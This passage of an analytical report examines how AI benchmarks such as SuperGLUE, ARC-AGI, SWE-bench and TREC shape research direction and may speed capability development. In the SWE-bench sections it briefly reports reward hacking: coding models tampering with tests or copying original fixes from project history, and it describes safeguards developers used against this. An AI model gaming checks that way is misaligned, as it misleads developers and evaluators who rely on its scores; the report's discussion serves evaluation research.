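Ott and colleagues also compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 that few people had adopted, to find what the popular ones share. Of the popular datasets, 35 per cent had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading university or company, compared with 20 per cent of the unpopular ones. Launching a dataset through a competition made no clear difference.

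These are only correlations. A group that sets up a leaderboard may also have made a better dataset or have more money to promote it. The catalogue also contains only about a third of the record-setting results, by the survey's estimate. But these omissions are unlikely to explain such a large imbalance, since an earlier check found that the missing papers tend to have little influence.

Some useful work has no benchmark to attract researchers. In another study, the same group compared medical AI benchmarks with what clinicians said they wanted. The clinicians' most urgent requests included help with documentation and administration, but the group found no benchmarks for either.

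### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues argue that even the best method often doesn't come first on every reasonable benchmark, which makes the choice of benchmark matter more. They say a method's success also depends on luck in which tasks the community has adopted, and they call this the benchmark lottery.

Suppose two groups have different methods for answering questions about buses, and the field has four possible tasks.

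| Task | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Timetables | 90 | 84 |
| Fares | 70 | 78 |
| Maps | 82 | 74 |
| Service notices | 66 | 76 |

If the organisers build a benchmark from timetables, fares and maps, method A wins with an average of 80.7 against 78.7. If they replace maps with service notices, method B wins by 79.3 to 75.3. There are four ways to pick three of these tasks, and each method wins under two of them, with no cheating and no change to either method. But if the organisers happened to choose the first set, other groups would copy method A, improve it and build tools for it, and after a few years its lead might no longer depend on which tasks were chosen.

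Dehghani and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on real scores from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, for about 55 strong models. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

The usual way of combining task scores is also arbitrary. *State-of-the-Art*, a 2025 paper on benchmarking culture, notes that GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, combines its task scores into one number with a simple unweighted average. Dehghani and colleagues object that this favours all-rounders. A model that is superb at one task and poor at another gets a low average, though many users need only the first task.

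The SuperGLUE calculation shows that the choice of tasks changes which model wins, but it is weaker evidence that this choice changes the course of research. Many of the 55 models were variants of the transformer, and a different choice of tasks can easily reverse small differences between similar models. If all six winners were closely related, the field might have ended up in much the same place whichever one it followed. To show that the lottery has made research worse, someone would need a case in which the order of two very different approaches depended on the tasks chosen, and the loser, after comparable investment, turned out to be better.

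### Neural networks and their rivals

Koch and Peterson believe that something like this happened on a much larger scale after AlexNet's win in 2012. The number of papers on rival methods stayed flat while the field grew fast, so those methods made up a shrinking share of its work. They call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single very productive crop.

They also point to what researchers stopped measuring. Machine learning papers used to include learning curves, which plot a system's accuracy against the number of examples it has trained on. A reader could see when one method learned from 100 examples what another needed 10,000 to learn. Tables that compare only final accuracy largely replaced these plots. A network doesn't rank lower in such a table for needing a million labelled photographs, using a great deal of electricity, or working in a way nobody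 can explain.

Large companies had little reason to object, since making a network bigger reliably raised its score. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that improvements from this approach may diminish, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough.

In a later paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson describe benchmarks and large networks as symbiotic. Benchmarks favoured accuracy, which large networks were unusually good at. The networks' opacity also made it harder for reviewers to judge them by theory or explanation, so the field came to depend more on benchmarks.

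It is hard to say how much of the narrowing was due to benchmarks. Neural networks also had a material advantage, because they could exploit graphics chips and very large datasets in ways that rival methods could not. Both became available shortly before the change, so the timing fits either explanation. Companies that wanted accurate products would have had good reason to switch to neural networks even if conference reviewers had never asked for top scores. Koch and Peterson accept that material and organisational causes mattered, and their interviews make it plausible that benchmarks added to them. Measuring how much benchmarks added would require a comparable field that had the same chips and data but no benchmarks, and there isn't one.

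### What concentration costs and what it buys

Lotfi and colleagues worry most about losing ideas that will later be useful for a purpose nobody has thought of yet. Biologists call it exaptation when a body part takes on a new function, as when parts of the jaw became small bones in the mammalian ear. An idea can be reused in this way only if somebody keeps it alive while it looks uncompetitive, and they argue that fewer such ideas survive when everyone judges research by the same standard.

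One of their examples is the LSTM, a network design for handling sequences that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. The field soon moved to support vector machines, and the paper attracted little attention for a decade. The design later powered widely used voice assistants.

The LSTM and every other idea on Lotfi and colleagues' list survived, which is an obvious problem for their argument. They concede that they can't point to an innovation that benchmarks eliminated, but reply that conservationists can't say which lost species would have proved essential either, and few people think this makes biodiversity worthless. That is a fair argument for keeping some variety in research, but funders can't use it to decide how much to pay for that variety. Lotfi and colleagues also cite a study that found AI research becoming less varied in its themes, though they grant that computing costs,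 industry structure and agreement on methods that work all contributed.

Defenders of concentrating research effort on shared benchmarks can point to how quickly the ImageNet contest changed researchers' minds about neural networks. The established methods were tested on the same photographs, so their supporters could not blame the choice of photographs for the result.

A common test also makes errors easier to find. Recht's group could check a decade of image research with one new set of photographs because so many models had been trained for the same task. Koch points out that, for some papers, perhaps five graduate students can examine the code and judge the contribution in detail, but a benchmark score lets many other people follow what has happened. Koch and colleagues also note that researchers have to use a benchmark heavily before anyone can know whether it is good.

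Cherry-picking is easier in fields without a standard test. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of recommender systems (which suggest films or products), where researchers are freer to choose their own datasets and scoring rules. Spreading research across more benchmarks could make the benchmark lottery less important but cherry-picking easier.

A shared leaderboard connects researchers very effectively, and mathematical models of scientific communities suggest that close connection involves a trade-off. Lotfi and colleagues cite work by Zollman (2007) in which closely connected groups of scientists reach agreement faster, but loosely connected groups are more likely to agree on the right answer.

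Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they suggest that conferences score papers in several ways, such as by novelty and by benchmark results, and accept the best papers on each measure. They also suggest choosing at random among papers of nearly equal quality. These changes could protect some unusual work with little downside. However, reviewers would have to agree on what counts as a promising new idea, which is part of the problem that benchmarks were meant to solve.

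### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize is an attempt to use a benchmark to redirect research. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had told Koch and Peterson that people would look for new directions only once the current approach stalled, and that spending a few billion dollars on making models bigger could always produce slightly better results. In June 2024, he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered prize money for approaches other than making models bigger.

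The contest used ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that Chollet had published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers should help little. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) say the contest aimed to encourage new ideas and open progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can handle unfamiliar problems. They set a target score of 85 per cent.

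The best score on the contest's hidden puzzles rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent that year. Some entrants had a language model write many short programs and kept those that reproduced the example grids. Others used test-time training, in which a model is adjusted on a puzzle's few examples before answering it. Both approaches differed from building a larger model. Many of these entries would not have existed without the prize, so they are better evidence that a benchmark caused research than any count of popular datasets. The prize's effect on researchers who didn't enter is less clear.

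Large commercial models later passed the contest's target, though without its tight limits on computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5 per cent on the original version of the test. By then the organisers had moved on to ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore unfamiliar interactive environments and work out what to do. People can solve all of these environments, but when the foundation released this version in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent.

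In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which includes features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation published both results on the same day, so the difference isn't progress over time. Only the Standard score is suitable for comparing Astra with its rivals.

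Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 per cent to 62.7 per cent in about six months, but the rise alone doesn't show that the benchmark sped up progress. Companies may have worked on this kind of problem because the benchmark gave them a public target, or their models may have improved at it as they improved generally. Researchers could check by testing the same models on similar environments that nobody had publicised. If scores rose just as fast there, the benchmark probably measured the improvement without causing much of it.

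Chollet and Knoop want the prize to produce research that brings AGI closer, which someone worried about acceleration risk would see as a drawback.

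## How benchmarks can speed capability development

A benchmark can speed up AI development in four ways. It can give developers a target to compete over, show them which changes improve a model, supply tasks to train on, and produce scores that attract investment. These effects depend on different conditions, so a test that is a poor source of training tasks might still attract investment.

The history of SWE-bench, a test of whether AI systems can fix problems in real software, involves all four and spans only about two and a half years. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started with about 90,000 proposed code changes to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They kept a change only if it resolved a reported issue, came with tests, and made at least one test go from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each, a system gets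 the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix (438,000 lines on average) and must write its own fix. A script then runs the project's tests, and the system gets a point if all pass. The best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks.

### A target to compete over

As a target, a benchmark can attract effort that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but only if developers care about the task and can compare their scores with their rivals'. It fails to do this if the task is so hard that nobody makes progress, so easy that everyone has finished it, or so valuable that developers were already working on it as hard as they could.

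Jimenez and colleagues wanted people to work on SWE-bench. They hoped that harder benchmarks would "help shape" the development of language models, and they described progress on SWE-bench as a step towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". They also saw that a top score of 2 per cent might put people off, so they released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler tasks.

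Researchers took up the challenge by designing a variety of scaffolds, which are programs that let a model open files, run commands and see the results, according to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025). Companies competed too. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the programmer Simon Willison called SWE-bench one of the tests that AI laboratories "love to list" when they release a model.

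It's unclear how much of this effort was new. Companies were already selling coding assistants in 2023, and programmers would have paid for better ones even without a leaderboard. SWE-bench more plausibly changed the kind of coding that AI developers worked on. Earlier tests such as HumanEval mostly required a few self-contained lines, whereas a SWE-bench fix can involve several files in a large project.

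### Feedback on small changes

A benchmark also tells developers which changes to keep as they hill-climb, and those decisions are only as good as the measurement.

Suppose a developer has two versions of a coding model that each solve about half the tasks. If the two scores come from independent samples of n tasks, chance alone will keep the difference between them within

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

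about 95 per cent of the time. For 500 tasks this comes to 6.2 percentage points, and for 5,000 tasks it comes to 2.0. Any smaller difference could easily be luck.

Suppose a change to the training recipe really adds two points. On 500 tasks, the measured gain would clear the six-point bar only about 9 per cent of the time, so a cautious developer would nearly always miss it. On 5,000 tasks, it would clear the lower bar about half the time. A bolder developer who keeps any change that scores higher would still discard this one about a quarter of the time with 500 tasks, but only about 2 per cent of the time with 5,000. Ten two-point gains, if they add up, would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to 70, and a team with the larger test will find far more of them.

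As with the image models, a smaller difference in scores can be distinguished from chance if both versions are tested on the same tasks. If their results differ on only one task in ten, the difference needed falls to 2.8 points on 500 tasks and 0.9 points on 5,000.

Larger tests cost more to run. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of a software task with a leading model at a dollar or more. At that price, comparing two versions on 5,000 tasks would cost at least $10,000. A large company could afford to do this every day, but most university groups could not.

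Feedback also fails when the score moves for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports the research group's own test runs, records a significant rise in scores in February 2026. The models were the same, but Epoch had improved the scaffold and the computing environment and changed the limits on how much text a model could read and write. A developer who altered the model and its scaffold in the same week would not know which change had raised the score.

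### How a test becomes a training environment

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) divides SWE-bench's data into two parts. The task context contains the issue, the project's code and the reference fix. The "gym environment" is a working copy of the software, with commands that run the tests and scripts that compute the score. Together, they give a developer most of what reinforcement learning requires, since the scripts can give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

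In a common version of the method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the value of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose a model tries a task eight times and passes twice. The average is 0.25, so each pass gets a value of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, and training pushes the model towards whatever it did in the two passes. If all eight attempts fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This would have been the usual outcome in 2023. With a success rate of 1.96 per cent on every task, about 85 per cent of groups of eight would contain no passes.

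A benchmark is poor training material when it is far too hard for the model or when the model has already mastered it. It is also poor material if the checker makes mistakes, because training then rewards the wrong behaviour.

Developers who want valid scores can't train on the test tasks, so they build new tasks in the same format. Jimenez and colleagues had released 19,000 training examples from 37 other projects, but without working copies of the software, so a model could imitate the fixes but couldn't practise writing its own and have them checked. In 2024, Pan and colleagues released SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 tasks that come with working copies of the software, drawn from 11 projects that don't appear in SWE-bench. They used SWE-bench's scripts to extract the tasks and to confirm that the reference fixes passed. Setting up the software took about 200 hours of human work.

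The researchers then had two commercial models attempt the tasks, kept 491 successful attempts, and trained a freely available model to imitate them. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the test, rose from 7.0 to 20.6 per cent. This was not yet reinforcement learning, and in the same setup the model gained nothing from training on its own successes. Still, a small group had nearly tripled a free model's score with the help of public scripts and a few hundred hours of work.

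Later collections are much larger. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) provides 32,079 runnable tasks in 20 programming languages, plus more than 120,000 others with setup instructions. An AI agent worked out how to install each project. Other models judged whether each issue was clear enough to act on, and Badertdinov and colleagues compared those judgements with human reviewers' judgements for SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers' work, which was meant to improve a benchmark, also helped to produce training data.

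### Wei's argument about checkable tasks

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, argues that if people can verify success at a task, developers can train a neural network to do it extremely well. Jason Wei made a similar argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), starting from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid quickly. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Someone can propose a new diet in a minute, but finding out whether it makes people healthier takes years.

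Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. By "verifiable" he means that a task has five properties:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- A checker can judge a solution within seconds.
- It can judge many solutions at once.
- Its verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
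- It can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Under these conditions, a model can train for a great many rounds and learn a lot from each. Wei treats being able to check solutions as equivalent to being able to build a training environment.

He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Anyone can mark a hard mathematics problem if they have an answer key, or a program if they have a good set of tests. Much of the work of building a benchmark is this kind of preparation. The builder only has to make the checker once, and if it is public, every developer can use it or copy its design.

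As evidence, Wei notes that almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei acknowledges, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. AI may have improved just as much at tasks that are hard to check, but few people would have scores that show it. The law is also hard to refute, because if AI keeps failing at a checkable task, a defender can say that the task isn't "solvable". A better test would pair easily checked tasks with hard-to-check tasks that people find equally difficult, and see which tasks AI learns first.

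Wei's mechanism is more convincing than his law. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a slow or unreliable checker makes that reward worse. This is enough to explain why developers would spend money on good checkers.

### The trade in training environments

Developers have been spending heavily on training environments. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter published by Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on them in the following year, though it may have spent less. Scale AI supplies training data to companies including Meta and DeepMind. Its head of product for environments told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.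 Another data company, Mercor, bought Deeptune in July 2026 to build environments for AI agents, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026).

*AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the same change in China. AI developers there used to buy labels for text and images, and now they want tasks, environments and checkers. The article reports that UniPat, a data company less than a year old, was negotiating to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

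American firms also sell to Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* found at least nine that do and estimated the data trade at roughly half a billion dollars. As EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out, that figure covers data services in general, and nobody has published a separate estimate for environments.

Some of these products closely resemble SWE-bench. According to ChinaTalk, vendors buy companies' private code, along with records of old bugs and how engineers fixed them. For office work, a vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint and pay consultants or designers to write a grading guide for slides. Such guides show that developers pay people to make vague tasks more checkable. According to SemiAnalysis, laboratories often hire outside firms to copy websites because the work is slow, routine programming.

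Reflection AI gathered several million training tasks from public collections, vendors and its own automated pipelines, then filtered them down to nearly one million for a four-week training run, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The initial pool of coding tasks included SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench V2. Reflection found public tasks useful early on, but they needed a lot of filtering before large-scale training, and it rejected all the public command-line tasks. Its own pipelines gave it the best combination of quality, difficulty and quantity. In one of them, an AI agent deletes a working feature from a program, and the model in training has to rebuild it.

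A company at this stage could probably do without any particular public benchmark as a source of tasks. A new company or a university group would need it more. The whole field would also have needed it more in 2024, when Pan and colleagues could not find a suitable environment for training software agents.

Even with a million tasks, training goes wrong if the model earns the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding model might tamper with the tests or find the original fix in the project's later history. Reflection deleted the later history, graded each fix on a separate copy of the software, and had another model check the fixes that passed for cheating.

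Buyers of environments also need to know whether their purchases are useful. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers now run experiments to see whether a supplier's data improves a model, and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. These experiments need a trustworthy test, so better benchmarks help developers spend their data budgets well.

### Scores that attract money

Investors and customers may also pay a developer more when its benchmark scores rise, and the developer can spend the money on chips and staff. This won't speed up development if investors and customers don't trust the scores or look at sales figures instead, or if something other than money limits the developer.

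There is little evidence that benchmark scores attract investment. Companies put SWE-bench scores in their launch announcements, so they evidently expect the scores to impress people. Huxiu also relays unconfirmed reports of buying questions to climb leaderboards, which would suggest that a high rank is valuable in itself. But neither fact shows that anyone invested more because of a score. An investor who can't program can easily understand a rise from 2 to 80 per cent, but a coding product with many paying customers is at least as persuasive. Scores probably matter most for young companies and for abilities that nobody sells yet.

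A higher benchmark score that doesn't reflect a real improvement can attract money about as well as one that does, as long as investors believe it. But when developers use benchmarks for feedback or as training tasks, a misleading score misdirects their own work.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because the original benchmark made models look worse than they were. Some of its tests rejected correct fixes, and some issue descriptions were too vague to act on. Three experienced developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

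Scores on the cleaned-up tasks cannot be compared with the old ones. On the original test, Claude 2 also had no tools and worked only from the files that a simple search program found. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that needed changing, its score rose from 1.96 to 4.8 per cent. The later climb to about 80 per cent therefore reflects better models, better scaffolds and a cleaner test.

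Even scores on Verified don't always cover the same tasks. Epoch uses 484 of the 500, because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before switching to all 500 for later models. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and Epoch calculates that it would change GPT-5 Mini's by only 0.1. Such differences matter mainly when models' scores are close, as the leading models' were by 2026.

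OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. With 500 tasks, chance alone could produce a gap of about five points between two scores at that level, so the whole industry's gain over those six months was barely large enough to detect.

To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three issues, but the description included only one.

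The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, and the best model had already reached 81. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs of contamination in every leading model it examined. It announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on Verified, and it advised other developers to do the same.

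### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a test with longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. AI agents under human supervision had judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, and software engineers had judged 249 to be broken in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

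| Task set | Tasks | How the builders chose them | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | Automatic filters | 1.96% in 2023 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Human review of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks | 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | Longer, more realistic tasks | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |

A model can score 80 per cent on a test with 30 per cent of its tasks broken because some broken tasks are too easy to pass and some models found the answers. The engineers thought that the tests for 9.4 per cent of the tasks checked too little, which would let incomplete fixes through. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.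 Epoch guards against this in its own runs of Verified by deleting the later records and cutting off internet access.

### Real gains and gains on the test

Suppose a model's score rises from 60 to 72 per cent on a public coding test, but only from 55 to 59 per cent on tasks of the same kind that its developer has never seen. About four of the twelve points gained on the public test then reflect better programming. The other eight come from something particular to that test, such as leaked answers or practice with its format, and would bring powerful AI closer only indirectly, if they help the developer raise money.

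Nobody has broken down the SWE-bench scores this clearly. OpenAI thinks gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly depended on how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Pan and colleagues found that models did worse on SWE-Gym than on SWE-bench, and suggested that developers had fitted their models and scaffolds too closely to SWE-bench. They also suggested that some harder projects in SWE-Gym could explain the gap.

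Other evidence points to real improvement. Pan and colleagues trained their model on different projects from those in the test, so it could not have succeeded by learning the test projects' code from SWE-Gym. Before training, even their largest model got stuck repeating the same action in 29.4 per cent of its attempts at Verified tasks. Training made this less common, which would be useful on any project.

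Training on checkable tasks may also improve a model's performance on other kinds of work, though the evidence is mixed. Reflection's model improved from 50.1 to 57.9 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, during training that included no search or browsing tasks. But its software engineering scores only held steady while Reflection trained it solely on mathematics, science and competitive programming. Both results come from Reflection's reporting on its own product. Scale AI's head of product told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some generalisation from reinforcement learning, "but there are fundamental limitations".

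If training mostly improves performance on tasks similar to those trained on, the risk that a benchmark will speed up AI development depends heavily on its subject. A real gain in programming makes that risk considerable, because programming is a large part of building the next AI system.

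## How much benchmarks have sped up progress

To measure how much SWE-bench sped up AI programming, researchers would need to know when AI systems would have reached their present skill without it. If the systems reached a certain level in January and would otherwise have reached it in May, the benchmark saved four months. Nobody can observe the second date, so researchers have to estimate it from expert opinion, trends, or similar skills that had no benchmark.

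An estimate of how much a benchmark sped up progress on one skill doesn't carry over to AI in general. A benchmark could make AI good at reading timetables two years sooner without making powerful AI arrive any sooner. It could also delay powerful AI, if it drew researchers away from a method that would have led to more progress.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls ImageNet "inseparable from the deep learning revolution". That is fair, but suitable graphics chips arrived at about the same time, so the history can't show how much the ImageNet contest added to progress.

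### What search researchers credited to TREC

The most serious attempt to quantify a benchmark's effect concerns search engines. Around 1990 Charles Wayne, of DARPA's speech programme, asked Donna Harman at NIST to build a large collection of documents for testing search systems. Harman suggested releasing it publicly, and in 1992 NIST held the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Each TREC test has a set of documents, a list of queries, and judgements about which documents are relevant to each query. The first TREC had about 750,000 documents, while the largest collection in common use before then had about 12,000.

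NIST later hired the research institute RTI International to work out what the programme had been worth. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) compared what happened with an imagined history in which public agencies never supported TREC. RTI surveyed search researchers and based its results on the 93 who worked for US organisations.

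One question asked respondents to imagine searching the 1999 web on a 1999 computer, which excluded gains from faster computers. They estimated how much faster they would find what they wanted with a 2009 search engine than with a 1999 one. The average answer was 215 per cent, which Rowe and colleagues treat as a little over twice as fast. Respondents then estimated how much of the improvement TREC had enabled, and the average was 32 per cent.

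Rowe and colleagues did not convert that share into time saved, but a rough estimate is possible. If everything except TREC produced 68 per cent of the decade's improvement, and would have continued at the same pace without it, search engines would have needed 10 / 0.68 = 14.7 years to get as good as they were in 2009. By this estimate, TREC got them there nearly five years sooner.

That is probably much too high. About 83 per cent of the respondents had attended a TREC workshop and nearly all had used its test data, and Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that people who benefited from the programme were more likely to answer. They also call both percentages highly subjective and leave them out of their calculation of TREC's benefits. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving search research, but told them that TREC's influence on web search had weakened from the early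 2000s, when its collections no longer kept up with those of the search companies. Most of the decade respondents were asked about came after that.

TREC was also more than a benchmark, since it ran workshops and published papers on what had worked and what had failed. But the test data seem to have been the most useful part. Of the respondents who used the data, 85 per cent called them very important to their research, while 55 per cent of those who attended the workshops said the same of the workshops.

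### Benefits per dollar

The study's main result is that research organisations gained at least $3.35 for every dollar that NIST and its partners spent on TREC. The figure rises to $5.07 if organisations that didn't respond gained in proportion to their research spending.

To get these figures, Rowe and colleagues asked each respondent whether TREC had been worth at least a certain amount to their organisation. They raised the amount after a yes and lowered it after a no. They calculated it as

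Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

Here M is a yearly fee for access to data ($200,000 for a company), N is the number of search researchers, R is the share whose work the respondent knew about, V is the yearly cost of a researcher (about $146,000), P is a percentage that starts at 50, and X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. A respondent who knew about the work of all ten researchers at a company that had used TREC for five years would first have been asked whether TREC had contributed at least $4.65 million. Rowe and colleagues accept that the opening figure in this kind of survey can influence people's final answers.

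A more basic problem is that saving money does not necessarily save time. Companies accounted for about 86 per cent of the benefits respondents reported. In follow-up interviews, many companies said they had considered the cost of reaching the same quality on the same schedule without TREC. If they were right, TREC made their research cheaper but no faster. Academics mostly counted the time they would have wasted, because few could have paid for collections like TREC's themselves.

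In other interviews, however, some researchers, particularly in companies, said that without TREC their projects would have been impossible and they would have worked on something else. The search engine Inktomi, for instance, started from a formula that a retired Berkeley researcher had published at TREC. So the financial return could reflect a speed-up of several years or almost none, depending on which companies would really have paid.

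### Why fast-rising scores are weak evidence

People often point to how quickly models' scores rise on new benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI released it in January 2025. The best models scored below 10 per cent at first, and later models have scored several times as high. Someone might conclude that the exam gave developers a target and that they reached it.

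But the organisers had tried the proposed questions on leading models and kept mainly those the models got wrong. Selecting questions this way lowers the first scores. For example, a model might have a one-in-five chance of answering any proposed question correctly. If the organisers run it once and discard the questions it gets right, its score on the rest is zero. If they run it again on those remaining questions, it will score about 20 per cent without having improved.

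Designers also aim for tasks that are slightly too hard for current systems. On a test like that, even steady progress looks like a breakthrough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relation between skill and scores with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply the score rises as capability passes difficulty. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 per cent.

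One estimate is that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Suppose α is 4 and the best model starts one unit below the first test's difficulty and two units below the second's.

| | At release | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test slightly out of reach | 2% | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| Much harder test | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 20% |

Capability grows at a constant rate in the table, and neither benchmark affects it. Yet the first test goes from almost impossible to nearly solved in three years. Someone who saw only the first row might think the benchmark sped up progress in the second year.

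The benchmarks people remember are also an unusual group. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of tests of language understanding, found the most progress on the two most popular, both versions of SQuAD, a reading test on which machines scored far above people by then. This fits the idea that a popular benchmark attracts effort, but a test may also become popular because its scores are rising. More entries also mean more chances at a lucky high score. Among tests with few entries, the survey found no relation between popularity and progress.

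### The acceleration of 2024

Combining many benchmarks avoids some of these problems. Ho and colleagues fitted their curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which put all the models and tests on one scale. On this scale, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with updated data and different units.

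The best models improved by 0.35 units per year until April 2024 and by 0.69 per year afterwards, almost twice as fast. The first SWE-bench paper appeared six months before the change, so the timing is consistent with coding benchmarks having caused the acceleration.

The timing also fits several other causes. After October 2024, every model that set a new record on the scale was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Benchmarks may have helped developers build these models, since the models are trained on tasks with checkable answers. But building them also required capable base models and a lot of computing power, and companies were spending far more on chips over the same period.

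The apparent acceleration in 2024 may not be real. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. But measurements of how long a task models can complete show a similar change in 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely. Epoch's September 2026 figures show the index growing by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the rate Epoch had earlier reported for the period after April 2024. The boom in training environments during 2025 and 2026 therefore has not produced an obvious second acceleration, though it may have kept growth from slowing.

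Benchmarks could have had a sizeable effect that these data don't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms, without more computing power, would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. If benchmarks were responsible for a third of that, progress without them would have been 0.45 units a year instead of 0.55, and each year's worth of progress would have taken nearly three months longer. That delay would matter a lot to someone worried about powerful AI. But the 95 per cent interval for the overall rate runs from 0.45 to 0.67, so the trend line can't detect an effect of this size. The estimate for algorithms is much less certain, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5.

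### Skills with and without a benchmark

A comparison group would help much more than a better trend line. If skills that got a benchmark improved faster than similar skills that didn't, causes that affect both, such as more chips, could not explain the difference. Nobody appears to have published a study that makes this comparison well, but a few studies come close.

Ho and colleagues estimated every model's capability twice, once using nine recent benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score, and once using ten on which none had. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, or about two months of progress at the recent rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

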